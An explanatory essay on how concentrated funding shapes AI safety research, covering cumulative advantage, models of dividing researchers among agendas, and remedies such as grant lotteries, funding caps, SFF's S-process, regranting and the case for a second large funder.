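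Anthropic's board may give the Public Benefit Fund another 2 per cent of the company for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rose by half and the board agreed, the fund would hold 7 per cent instead of 5, and its shares would be worth 2.1 times as much. This growth would be cumulative advantage within AI safety only if the fund's grants in turn strengthened Anthropic's place in the field, for example by training researchers whom the company later hired.

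The evidence for cumulative advantage is more direct among grantees. SFF lets about 40 people approve small, fast grants, and anyone who receives one is guaranteed consideration in its next main round. Over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. BlueDot offers to introduce the new projects it funds to larger funders, including Coefficient and Longview. In both cases, a first grant helps a project seek a second, whether it won the first on merit or by luck.

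Individual successes are weaker evidence of the effect of early grants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes how Timaeus, a research group, began with $143,000 in 2023 and later merged with Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund chose this example while raising money for its own programme, and Coefficient funded Resolution partly because of its leader, Geoffrey Irving. Timaeus might also have found other support without the first grant.

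Larger renewals can also be misleading, because a grantee can receive more money but a smaller share of its funder's spending. Coefficient is giving Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, $68 million over three years. That is more than twice what it gave over the previous four years, and at least 2.7 times as much per year. But Coefficient's commitments to AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so Epoch's share of them could be smaller than before.

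Reputation from another field may also help researchers get funding. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after first speaking to him. This would be a Matthew effect if Coefficient would have turned away an unknown mathematician with an equally good plan. But the medal is also evidence of ability, and a famous mathematician may be better at interesting leading mathematicians in AI safety, which is the institute's purpose.

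A 2026 competition would allow a better test. Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing. If those projects had looked as promising as the winners, tracking how much money both groups raise later would be close to comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff.

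## Whether concentration narrows the research agendas

AI safety researchers pursue several *research agendas*, lines of work that each have a shared problem and a shared approach. Some researchers trace how a model arrives at its answers, for example, while others test whether it can do dangerous things. Critics worry that a field with one dominant funder and a few leading companies will end up with too few agendas. Their worry depends on four claims:

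1. A few people allocate most of the money and recognition.
2. Researchers adapt their work to what those people prefer.
3. Those people tend to make the same mistakes.
4. The field needs several agendas at once.

If all four are true, too few researchers will work on the agendas that these people overlook, and one of those agendas may be the one that would have worked.

### Where money and recognition come from

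The claim about money is most accurate for philanthropy, where Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest specialist funder. But governments have also announced large programmes since 2023. In a collection of 79 AI safety grants and budgets worth $764 million, government bodies account for about 44 per cent, though some budgets cover several years. Canada's $36.5 million covers five years, or $7.3 million a year, which is less than 2 per cent of what Coefficient gave in 2025.

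Recognition is less concentrated than funding. Reviewers at machine learning conferences decide which papers to accept, and most AI safety papers there acknowledge no specialist philanthropic funder. A professor with a university salary can ignore Coefficient's preferences, while an independent researcher or a small nonprofit often can't. The people who depend on philanthropy are probably also the most likely to study questions that interest neither conferences nor companies, so a mistake by the main funder could harm those agendas most.

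### Whether researchers follow the money

The language model that identified 2,328 safety papers at three machine learning conferences also sorted them into 17 topics:

| Topic | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Trace how a model arrives at its answers | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train models to act as people intend | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Protect models from inputs designed to cause errors | 298 | 13% |
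| Red-teaming | Find failures by attacking models | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Block harmful uses | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other topics | | 267 | 11% |

The effective number of topics is 6.1, compared with an effective number of 1.8 specialist funders in 2025, so the research is more varied than the funding. The topic figure depends on the categories used, and would fall to 4.2 if robustness, red-teaming and safeguards counted as one topic. Robustness had the most papers from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

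Grants do not predict these shares well. Interpretability received only about $1 million of the $764 million, while evaluations of AI systems received about $97 million. Yet there are twelve times as many papers on interpretability as on evaluating dangerous capabilities. This is only rough evidence that researchers don't follow funders, because about two thirds of the evaluation money is the budgets of three government institutes, which may publish their results outside conferences. The grants also exclude what companies such as Anthropic spend on interpretability, so some researchers may be following the companies instead.

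A funder can also narrow a field without any researcher switching problems. Suppose 50 researchers work on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one. Each year, 80 per cent of those on the easy problem and 20 per cent of those on the hard one have results, and the funder renews only the grants of researchers with results. After two renewals, 32 people are left on the easy problem and 2 on the hard one, so the easy problem's share has risen from 50 to 94 per cent.

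Something similar may have happened to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. It was one of the field's first agendas, pursued mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Donors came to prefer experiments on large language models, and in 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communication and policy. But MIRI's leaders had concluded that the research was unlikely to succeed in time, so funders may not have been the main reason for the change. Agent foundations now accounts for about 1 per cent of the conference papers, though its researchers often publish elsewhere.

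An agenda's share of a field can fall without the agenda shrinking. In a list of 323 events from the field's history, sorted into 18 directions, work on foundations and long-term strategy accounts for 67 per cent of the events from 2005 to 2013 but 6 per cent of those since 2024. The first period has only nine events, so the number of events on these topics was six in the first period and about five in the second. The older agendas may have stayed much the same size while newer ones grew.

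An agenda can also disappear from the field because it succeeded. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies then adopted it for their commercial models. A keyword search for this and related methods finds 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, but many of the later authors probably don't think of their work as safety research.

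### Whether funders make the same mistakes

Suppose five funders each have a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a good agenda. If they judge independently, all five will overlook it about 0.2 per cent of the time. If they all follow the same adviser, the chance that all five overlook it is 30 per cent. AI safety's funders are somewhere in between, since some share evaluators and advisers but others choose grants by quite different procedures.

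Funders have converged at times. A 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's grant database found about $28 million for technical AI safety that year, about two thirds of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Several governments were setting up institutes to evaluate AI models around the same time. But Open Philanthropy put its own total for 2024 at about $50 million. If none of the money missing from the analysis was for evaluations and benchmarks, their share was under 40 per cent.

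Funders can converge on the same research without anyone making a mistake. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, every funder had the same good reason to want better tests of AI models. To find shared errors, researchers could ask several funders to rank the same proposals separately, then track the ones that all of them rejected. If many of those projects succeeded with other money, the funders would have made the same mistake.

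### Why one good agenda may not be enough

A field can benefit from pursuing a second agenda even when everyone agrees that the first is better. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They agree that X-ray crystallography is more likely to reveal it than guesswork and model-building, so they all choose crystallography, and they are "still working on the problem." Each chemist chose sensibly, but once a method has plenty of people, one more adds very little.

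Suppose that n researchers give agenda A a 0.6n/(n + 10) chance of success, and that the same number would give agenda B a chance of 0.3n/(n + 10). A is always twice as promising as B for a given number of people. If a hundred researchers all work on A, the chance of success is 60/110, or about 0.55. If 70 work on A and 30 on B, the chances are 0.525 and 0.225. When the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is

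1 − (1 − 0.525) × (1 − 0.225) ≈ 0.63

Moving 30 people away from A reduces its chance by only two percentage points. Most of the gain comes from the first few people on B, since a 90/10 split already gives 0.61. Every split from 50/50 to 80/20 is within a percentage point of the best, so a funder doesn't need to know the ideal split as long as it avoids leaving B with almost no one.

In a field of only five researchers, by contrast, putting everyone on A gives a 20 per cent chance of success, and moving one person to B lowers that chance slightly. Concentration may therefore have been reasonable when AI safety had only a handful of researchers.

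Kitcher also argued that ambition can spread researchers out without anyone planning it. Suppose success on either agenda brings a prize, which each person working on that agenda is equally likely to win. With 70 people on A and 30 on B, everyone has a 0.75 per cent chance of a prize, so nobody gains by switching. Selfish researchers would therefore end up very close to the best division.

The Matthew effect could upset this balance if people gave less credit for success on B because nobody eminent worked on it. But the effect would have to be strong. If B's prize were worth half as much as A's, 14 people would still choose B. Everyone would choose A only if B's prize were worth less than about a fifth of A's.

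Ambition does less to spread researchers across agendas when an agenda needs many people before it makes progress. Kitcher's second model allows for this. If 100 researchers all work on A, and each agenda needs 30 to reach its full chance of success (0.6 for A and 0.3 for B), a researcher who moves to B alone has a 0.1 per cent chance of a prize, compared with 0.6 per cent for staying on A. Nobody will move alone, although ten people who moved together would each have a chance of about 0.8 per cent. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole group might solve the problem.

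A large funder could do the same by hiring ten people for B at once. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, also argues that the spread of research effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on such an invisible hand. Concentrated funding can therefore add an agenda that competition among individual researchers would never start.

### Agendas that fail together

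The benefit of a second agenda depends heavily on whether it can succeed where the first one fails. The following table keeps each agenda's own chance of success the same and changes only how the two are related:

| Relation between the agendas | Success with all 100 on A | Success with 70 on A and 30 on B |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can succeed | 54.5% | 75.0% |
| They succeed or fail independently | 54.5% | 63.2% |
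| Both need an assumption that is 80% likely to be true | 54.5% | 60.2% |
| Both need an assumption that is 60% likely to be true | 54.5% | 55.3% |
| B can succeed only if A does | 54.5% | 52.5% |

In the fourth row, if the assumption is true, A succeeds with probability 0.525/0.6 = 0.875 and B with probability 0.225/0.6 = 0.375, so at least one of them succeeds about 92 per cent of the time. Since the assumption is true only 60 per cent of the time, the overall chance of at least one success is 55.3 per cent, and splitting the researchers has gained almost nothing.

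Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, which is the case most favourable to splitting. He wrote that the assumption only simplified the algebra and that similar conclusions hold without it. The last two rows show that those conclusions don't hold for agendas that share a weakness.

Much of AI safety may share a weakness, because interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training all rely heavily on experiments with existing models. If the findings don't carry over to far more capable systems, these agendas could fail together, and having several of them would protect the field little more than having one. Agent foundations depends less on today's models, but it assumes that real AI systems will resemble its idealised agents. Adding a few researchers to agent foundations might therefore help the field more than adding the same number to another way of testing current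 models.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, a regular survey of the field, lists dozens of agendas and tries to match each to the problems it could help with. This is more useful than counting agendas because it can show which problems nobody is trying to solve.

### Whether researchers should communicate less

Researchers can also abandon an agenda because they all hear about the same misleading result. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria living in it. Other researchers largely gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Thirty years later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall published evidence for the bacterial explanation, and they won the Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

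In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) used a computer model to study this kind of problem. In the model, doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50 per cent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time, without knowing whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses whichever treatment seems better, then updates that opinion using results from their own patients and from the patients of colleagues they are in contact with.

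If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can turn all of them against the new treatment. They then stop using it, so no new data can correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, some are likely to keep trying it and eventually persuade the rest. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were more often right but took longer to agree. In a later version of the model, stubbornness had a similar benefit. But when doctors were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds, so diversity helped only when it was temporary.

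The two treatments in Zollman's model are hard to tell apart because their success rates, both about 50 per cent, differ by only 0.1 percentage points. A trial with 1,000 patients would measure either rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated the simulations with larger differences between the treatments, larger trials and groups of up to 100 researchers. Having fewer connections between researchers improved accuracy only when the group was small, each trial produced little data and the treatments were close in quality. Otherwise it slowed learning without improving accuracy. In their 2016 preprint, they called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

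A young field may fall within the narrow range where Zollman's result holds, since it has few people and its agendas are hard to compare. But larger studies would also protect the field from misleading results, without withholding findings from anyone. A funder could also pay someone to check an influential negative result before everyone gives up on the idea. For example, repeating Palmer's study with a different stain might have corrected its result decades earlier.

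### Copying what appears to work

A field can become narrower even if nobody cares about fame and no funder has any power. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates groups of 20 to 200 scientists trying to explain an artificial world. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that predicts observations. The scientists collect and share data, and copy parts of one another's theories. They can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data collected so far, but Louis and Dubova can also check it against the whole artificial world.

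Across 2,301 simulations, the simulated scientists consistently overrated their own theories. They overrated them more when they strongly preferred to copy theories that seemed successful, and their predictions were also much more alike. The typical distance between the predictions of scientists in the same community was 5.5 when this preference was strong and 20.7 when it was weak.

Copying success improved the worst theories but made the best ones worse, and hardly changed the average. This held even in communities that were good at recognising the best theories. In those communities, the top quarter of theories had a median error of 87.5, compared with 67.7 where scientists copied without regard to success. In another simulation, groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

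Louis and Dubova then searched for the settings that made theories look most successful. These settings ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for real success. They also produced a Gini coefficient of 0.69 for how often scientists copied each theory, within the 0.63 to 0.80 range that Louis and Dubova measured for citations in five real fields. The match is weak evidence that real scientists behave this way, because many other processes can produce the same inequality.

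The model's artificial world may also differ from the problems that real scientists face, as Louis and Dubova acknowledge. For example, all the scientists in a given simulation follow the same copying rule, and each can hold only one theory at a time. If the result does apply to AI safety, its importance depends on what the field needs. If one excellent method would be enough, losing the best ideas is very harmful. But if the main danger comes from the company with the worst safeguards, copying could reduce the risk by helping that company catch up.

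### Working where progress is easy

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued on LessWrong in December 2024 that most of the field works on problems because they are easy. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his account, newcomers who try the hard problems make no progress and then leave the field or switch problems. Those who choose easier problems get results and stay, so the field fills up with people working on problems that may not matter.

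The conference papers are compatible with Wentworth's criticism, since the largest topics all allow experiments on existing models. But that doesn't show these topics are less important. Interpretability may be both easier to study than agent foundations and more useful. Wentworth does theoretical work himself, so he may overestimate its value, and people who run experiments may underestimate it.

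If Wentworth is right, having more funders would not necessarily help. Ten independent funders who all reward visible progress would fill the field with the same easy problems as one funder who does. A single funder willing to support people for years without results would do better, but if Brandt has nothing to show after five years on a hard problem, that funder can't easily tell whether she is close to a solution or has made no progress.

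### Short deadlines and deliberate spreading

Some researchers expect dangerous AI systems within a few years and think the field should focus on whatever seems most likely to help by then. Kitcher's reasoning partly supports them. If the chance of success depends on the total time researchers spend, a hundred people with a tenth of the time can do only as much as ten people with all of it. With a tenth of the time, putting everyone on agenda A in the earlier example would give a 30.0 per cent chance of success, and the best split would give 30.4 per cent. Trying a second agenda would barely raise or lower the chance of success.

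Kitcher similarly argues that dividing researchers between two rival theories helps a field find out which is right, but that a late answer may be worth much less than early progress with the correct theory. If both theories seem about equally likely to be true, dividing the researchers is still better, because putting everyone on one theory carries about an even chance of choosing the wrong one. Concentration therefore makes sense only if one theory is clearly more likely to be true and time is short, and AI safety researchers disagree about both conditions.

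A single large funder can also choose to support varied research. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas, including attacks on language models, interpretability, theories of how training influences a model's behaviour, and entirely new proposals for aligning systems more capable than people. This was a much wider range than its grants the year before, which had gone mostly to evaluations, at least among those listed in its public database.

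The call does not show how widely Open Philanthropy spread the money. An even split would have been about $1.9 million per area, but most applicants may have chosen the same few areas. The $40 million was only about a tenth of what the organisation gave to AI safety in 2025. Researchers would need to compare the grants in each area before and after the call to tell whether it changed the field.

The same organisation chose the 21 areas and judged the applications. Even if it spread the money evenly across those areas, its staff could still reject every proposal that conflicts with an assumption they all share. Adding a second funder with different views would protect the field against this better than adding another research area.

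## Lotteries, caps and other remedies

Adding a second funder can make a field depend less on a few people's judgement. Other remedies change how each funder awards money. A funder can draw lots when its reviewers can't tell which proposals are better, limit how much funding one researcher may hold, or encourage rejected applicants to try again. Lotteries have the most evidence behind them.

### How a partial lottery works

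Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 20. Its reviewers agree that 10 are clear winners and reject 60, but they can't rank the other 30. The funder pays for the 10 winners and draws lots among the 30 for the remaining 10 grants, giving each a one-in-three chance.

Without the draw, the panel would need another way to choose 10 of the 30, and reputation is an easy tie-breaker. If Adler and nine other well-known applicants are among the 30, a panel that favours familiar names will give them all ten grants. A lottery would give them three or four on average. If Brandt is among the 30 every year, she never wins a grant from such a panel, but a lottery gives her a 70 per cent chance of at least one in three attempts.

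The lottery changes only this last step. It can't help Brandt if the reviewers put her among the 60 because they had never heard of her, which is one reason some funders also hide applicants' names. It also doesn't stop one grant from leading to the next. If later panels don't know that Adler won his grant in a draw, they may treat it as evidence of merit. The funder could publish which grants it drew by lot, but the winners might then get less credit for them.

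### What four funders have tried

| Scheme | What reviewers decide | What the lottery decides |
|---|---|---|
| Health Research Council of New Zealand, Explorer Grants | Which proposals are fundable | Which fundable proposals get money |
| Volkswagen Foundation, "Experiment!" | About half of the winners, and which other proposals are good enough | The other half of the winners |
| Swiss National Science Foundation, all schemes | The ranking | Ties at the funding line |
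| British Academy, Small Research Grants | Which proposals pass a quality threshold | Which of those get money |

New Zealand's Health Research Council started its lottery in 2013, before any other major government funder. The lottery awards Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each, for untested ideas that could transform a field. Three panel members read each proposal without seeing the applicant's name and vote on whether it is viable and potentially transformative. Proposals with at least two votes enter the draw (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020, *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*).

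The lottery affected fewer funding decisions than its publicity suggests. Between 2013 and 2019, the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications, and 56 of the other 86 received grants. In 2016 and 2018, the council had enough money for every fundable proposal, so the draw made no difference.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed the applicants, of whom 39 per cent replied. Of the respondents, 63 per cent accepted the lottery for these grants. Among those who knew their results, 78 per cent of winners accepted it, compared with 44 per cent of people the panels had rejected. Applicants still had to convince a panel before entering the lottery, and three quarters of all respondents said the lottery had made no difference to how long they spent on their application.

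A random draw also tests the effect of a grant more cleanly than a comparison of applicants near a funding line. A later analysis followed 88 New Zealand researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. With so few people, the effect on publications could be anything from a fall of a third to a rise of 39 per cent. These figures don't show whether winners found it easier to get their next grant.

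The scheme's future is uncertain. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) announces seven new Explorer Grants, but eHealthNews.nz's *Changes ahead for health research funding* (2026) reports that the government will abolish the council and move its research money to a new body.

From 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, used both a jury and a lottery in a programme for risky ideas. Applicants submitted anonymous three-page proposals and could win up to €120,000. The jury chose its favourites, and the foundation then drew about as many again at random from the proposals the jury considered good enough.

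Röbbecke and Simon (2023) evaluated the programme in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*. Among the grantees who answered their survey, women made up 8 of 48 (17 per cent) from the years before the lottery and 19 of 75 (25 per cent) from the years after it began. In groups this small, a difference of this size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The foundation also made many more grants a year once the lottery began, which might by itself have changed the mix of winners.

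The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only to break ties. It tested this in a fellowship programme from 2018 to 2020 and has allowed it in all its schemes since 2021, according to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) proposes identifying ties with a statistical model that estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. If there is money for 20 grants, a proposal with a range of 3rd to 11th is funded, while one with a range of 14th to 27th goes into the draw.

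Such ties are uncommon. When the SNSF tried the method on one round of early-career fellowships, only two of its five panels had any proposals to draw from. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that panels drew lots for 8 of 134 applications in another set. A lottery on this scale costs almost nothing, but it can hardly change how concentrated funding is.

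The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, uses its lottery much more widely. Since 2022, it has awarded grants of up to £10,000 by drawing lots among all the proposals that pass a quality check, about 60 per cent of those submitted. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70 per cent and that the trial will continue until 2028.

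Researchers of Asian heritage made up 13 per cent of applicants and 11 per cent of award holders before the British Academy introduced its lottery, and 19 and 17 per cent afterwards. Both shares rose by six percentage points, so the main change seems to be in who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …?*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships. They estimate that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

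More applicants also mean more work and more rejections. The British Academy wanted to reduce the burden on its assessors, but they now have about twice as many proposals to check. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19 per cent.

### Do lotteries reward weak work?

Many researchers worry that a lottery will fund worse projects. Even among the Volkswagen programme's grantees, 70 per cent thought this was a risk. A partial lottery at least excludes proposals that reviewers considered too weak to fund. How much quality is lost by choosing randomly among the rest depends on how well reviewers can rank them. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that panels can't rank proposals accurately enough to identify the best ones.

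Suppose the panel in the example had to rank the 30 inseparable proposals, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.2 with their true quality. Its top ten would average about a fifth of a standard deviation better than a random ten. Across all 20 grants, the lottery would lower average quality by only a tenth of a standard deviation, because it doesn't affect the 10 clear winners. A correlation of 0.6 would triple the loss, but a panel that could rank the proposals that well could probably separate them.

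The Volkswagen programme allows a direct comparison because a jury chose some projects and a draw chose others. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60 per cent of the grantees in each group produced publications. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 60 grantees, so a real gap of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the publications.

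The objection is stronger where the lottery covers a wider range of proposals. The British Academy doesn't exempt the strongest proposals from its lottery, so an outstanding proposal has the same chance of funding, about one in three, as one that only just passed review.

A German foundation for innovation in higher education goes further by drawing lots before anyone reviews the proposals. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, describe its 2024 round, which attracted 6,033 short expressions of interest. The foundation invited 500 randomly chosen applicants to write full proposals and received 461. Reviewers picked 152 of these, about a third, but most good ideas never reached them because the lottery had already excluded them.

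Applicants and their collaborators spent about 72 hours on each full proposal, so the lottery saves a lot of work. Luebber and colleagues estimate that it cost €4.2 million in staff time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to had written a full proposal. The estimate relies on what applicants said they would have done. Women received 47 per cent of the grants in 2024, up from 38 per cent in 2022. But the 2022 round was first come, first served, so the increase doesn't show that the lottery treats women better than ordinary peer review does.

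### Caps on money and caps on applications

Unlike a lottery, which affects who wins a close competition, a cap on funding stops someone who already has several grants from winning another. In May 2017, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed assigning points to each type of grant and limiting every investigator to 21 points. A standard R01 grant was worth 7, so the limit was equivalent to three R01s. NIH expected this to affect about 6 per cent of its investigators and free enough money for about 1,600 more grants.

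Researchers objected that the cap would penalise the most productive laboratories and discourage them from collaborating, since shared grants also used up points. NIH withdrew the proposal in June and instead set aside money for early- and mid-career researchers, starting with $210 million that year. Nobody therefore knows what the cap would have done. The studies showing diminishing returns to large grants support the cap only if the researchers who received the money instead would have used it better. Adler might also have evaded the cap by putting a junior colleague's name on his next application.

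Since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead investigator for most types of grant. It introduced the limit after some people, possibly with the help of AI, submitted very large numbers of applications, including one who submitted more than 40 in a single round.

A limit on applications protects reviewers' time but does little to reduce the concentration of grants. If one in five of Adler's proposals succeeds and each grant lasts five years, six applications a year are enough to keep six grants running, twice as many R01s as the 2017 cap would have allowed. The limit may even hurt Brandt more than Adler. If only one in ten of her proposals succeeds, she has a 47 per cent chance of at least one grant with six applications, compared with 65 per cent with ten.

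In AI safety, a funder could cap its share of each grantee's budget. This would make grantees less dependent on it, but the field might shrink. If Coefficient Giving had refused to provide more than half of any grantee's income in 2025, and grantees had not found money elsewhere, its grants could not have exceeded the $157 million that the other main specialist funders gave. The combined total would have fallen from $566 million to at most $314 million.

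### Encouraging rejected applicants to try again

In the six-funder replication of the Dutch study, early winners later did better mainly because they applied again more often. A funder could therefore help applicants who narrowly missed funding by telling them how close they came, advising them on a new proposal or reviewing it faster.

New Zealand's lottery already provides some of this information. Applicants learn whether the panel declined their proposal, found it "fundable but not funded", or funded it. An applicant with the middle result knows she lost by chance and can enter the same idea again, whereas a conventional rejection letter might have led her to give up on it.

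The Canadian Institutes of Health Research gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it couldn't fund. This may be one reason why the six-funder study found no advantage for early winners there. A trial that offered bridge grants or detailed feedback to randomly chosen near misses would give a clearer answer.

Encouraging rejected applicants to try again wastes their time if they have little chance of being funded. New Zealand's applicants took a median of ten days to prepare even a short proposal. If 100 rejected applicants try again and 20 succeed, the other 80 will have spent about 800 days on unsuccessful proposals. The 20 new winners will also displace other applicants unless the budget grows. It therefore makes more sense to encourage people near the funding line than everyone who was rejected.

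### Several judges for one fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses an allocation procedure called the S-process to try to avoid decisions by a single grantmaker or by committee consensus. Each evaluator estimates how valuable the first dollar would be to each project and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. Donors state how much they want to rely on each evaluator. A computer program then simulates the evaluators taking turns to spend small amounts on whatever they value most at that point. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their figures, and the donors make the final decisions.

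In a small example, two evaluators have $50,000 each. The first evaluator values the first dollar at 9 for Brandt's project and 6 for Adler's, while the second values it at 1 and 6. Both think the value falls by 1 for every $10,000 a project receives. On her own, the first evaluator would give Brandt $40,000 and Adler $10,000. But the second gives all his money to Adler, so the first can give her whole $50,000 to Brandt. A panel that gave a single $100,000 grant to the project with the higher average score would have chosen Adler, by 6 to 5.

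The procedure therefore favours projects that one evaluator strongly supports over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This helps unusual research agendas, but one evaluator's mistake can also get a bad project funded. Evaluators may also understate the value of a popular project in the hope that others will pay for it.

The process is also slow. SFF's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, and it planned to announce results between September and November. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka of LessWrong announced in 2026, uses the same procedure but aims to take less of everyone's time and run four rounds a year. Lightcone Commons planned to announce its first results two months after its August deadline.

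In *regranting*, a donor gives several people their own budgets, and each can fund projects without a committee's approval. Manifund hosts such a programme. Its regrantors can get money to a project within days, and their grants are public.

Regranting can help Brandt if the regrantors know different people. If each of ten regrantors has a 10 per cent chance of having heard of her, and their circles don't overlap, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one has. If all ten know the same people, the chance is 10 per cent. Regranting may therefore replace a preference for famous researchers with a preference for well-connected ones, unless regrantors also read applications from strangers.

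### The case for a second large funder

SFF and regranting let several people decide how to spend one pool of money. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, wants to divide the money as well. He argues that two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big, in AI safety and in other causes Coefficient supports.

Lewars's main reason for wanting a second large funder is that a single programme officer's decision can determine whether a grantee survives. He says he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A second large funder could support good projects the first had overlooked, and would protect grantees if the first lost its money or reputation. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the foundation connected with it collapsed too. Lewars points out that this did great damage even though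 the foundation had provided only a small part of the money in effective altruism.

He also doubts that one organisation can grow fast enough to spend the money that may soon come from people who have made fortunes at AI companies. He guesses, as a rough rule, that a large grantmaker can at most double its giving each year, though Coefficient expects to more than double its AI safety grants in 2026. Even if Coefficient can spend the money well, the field would become more dependent on this one funder.

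Lewars accepts that a new funder would have drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so it might hire them away from existing funders, and its early grants would probably be worse than Coefficient's. Two funders might also unknowingly pay for the same work. He thinks these drawbacks are mostly temporary and that donors can reduce them by expanding medium-sized funders instead of creating new ones. He runs an advisory firm and a fund that could gain from this advice, and says that readers should discount it for that reason.

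A shared talent pool is a more lasting problem. If the second funder hires people with the same training and friends as the first, it will tend to reject the same proposals. Lewars replies that plenty of capable people work outside effective altruism, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. This answer works better for global health than for AI safety, where a grantmaker may need to judge whether a technical agenda makes sense. Machine learning researchers with no ties to the existing funders would be more useful there.

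The objection he takes most seriously is the *unilateralist's curse*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues described. When any one of several funders can pay for a project, the most optimistic of them decides whether it goes ahead. Suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each funder's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If funders pay whenever their estimate is above zero, a single funder will fund the project 16 per cent of the time. With five independent funders, the chance that at least one will fund it is 58 per cent.

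Lewars replies that AI wealth would probably create fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size, and that a lone funder can also back a harmful project, with no peer to dissuade it. A limit of fifteen is not very reassuring, since with fifteen independent funders the chance that at least one backs the harmful project in this example is 93 per cent. His suggestion that funders compare notes is more promising. If a project needed the support of two of the five funders, the chance of the harmful one being funded would fall to 18 per cent, almost as low as with a single funder.

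The same rule would hardly ever block a good project. A project with a true value of +1 would get money 84 per cent of the time from a single funder, and 99.7 per cent of the time if any two of five had to agree. These figures assume that the funders err independently, and the advantage disappears if they all rely on the same adviser. The rule would slow down grants and remove the benefit of one enthusiastic supporter, so it makes most sense for projects that could do serious harm. A theoretical project like Brandt's, which at worst would waste the money, could still go ahead with one funder.
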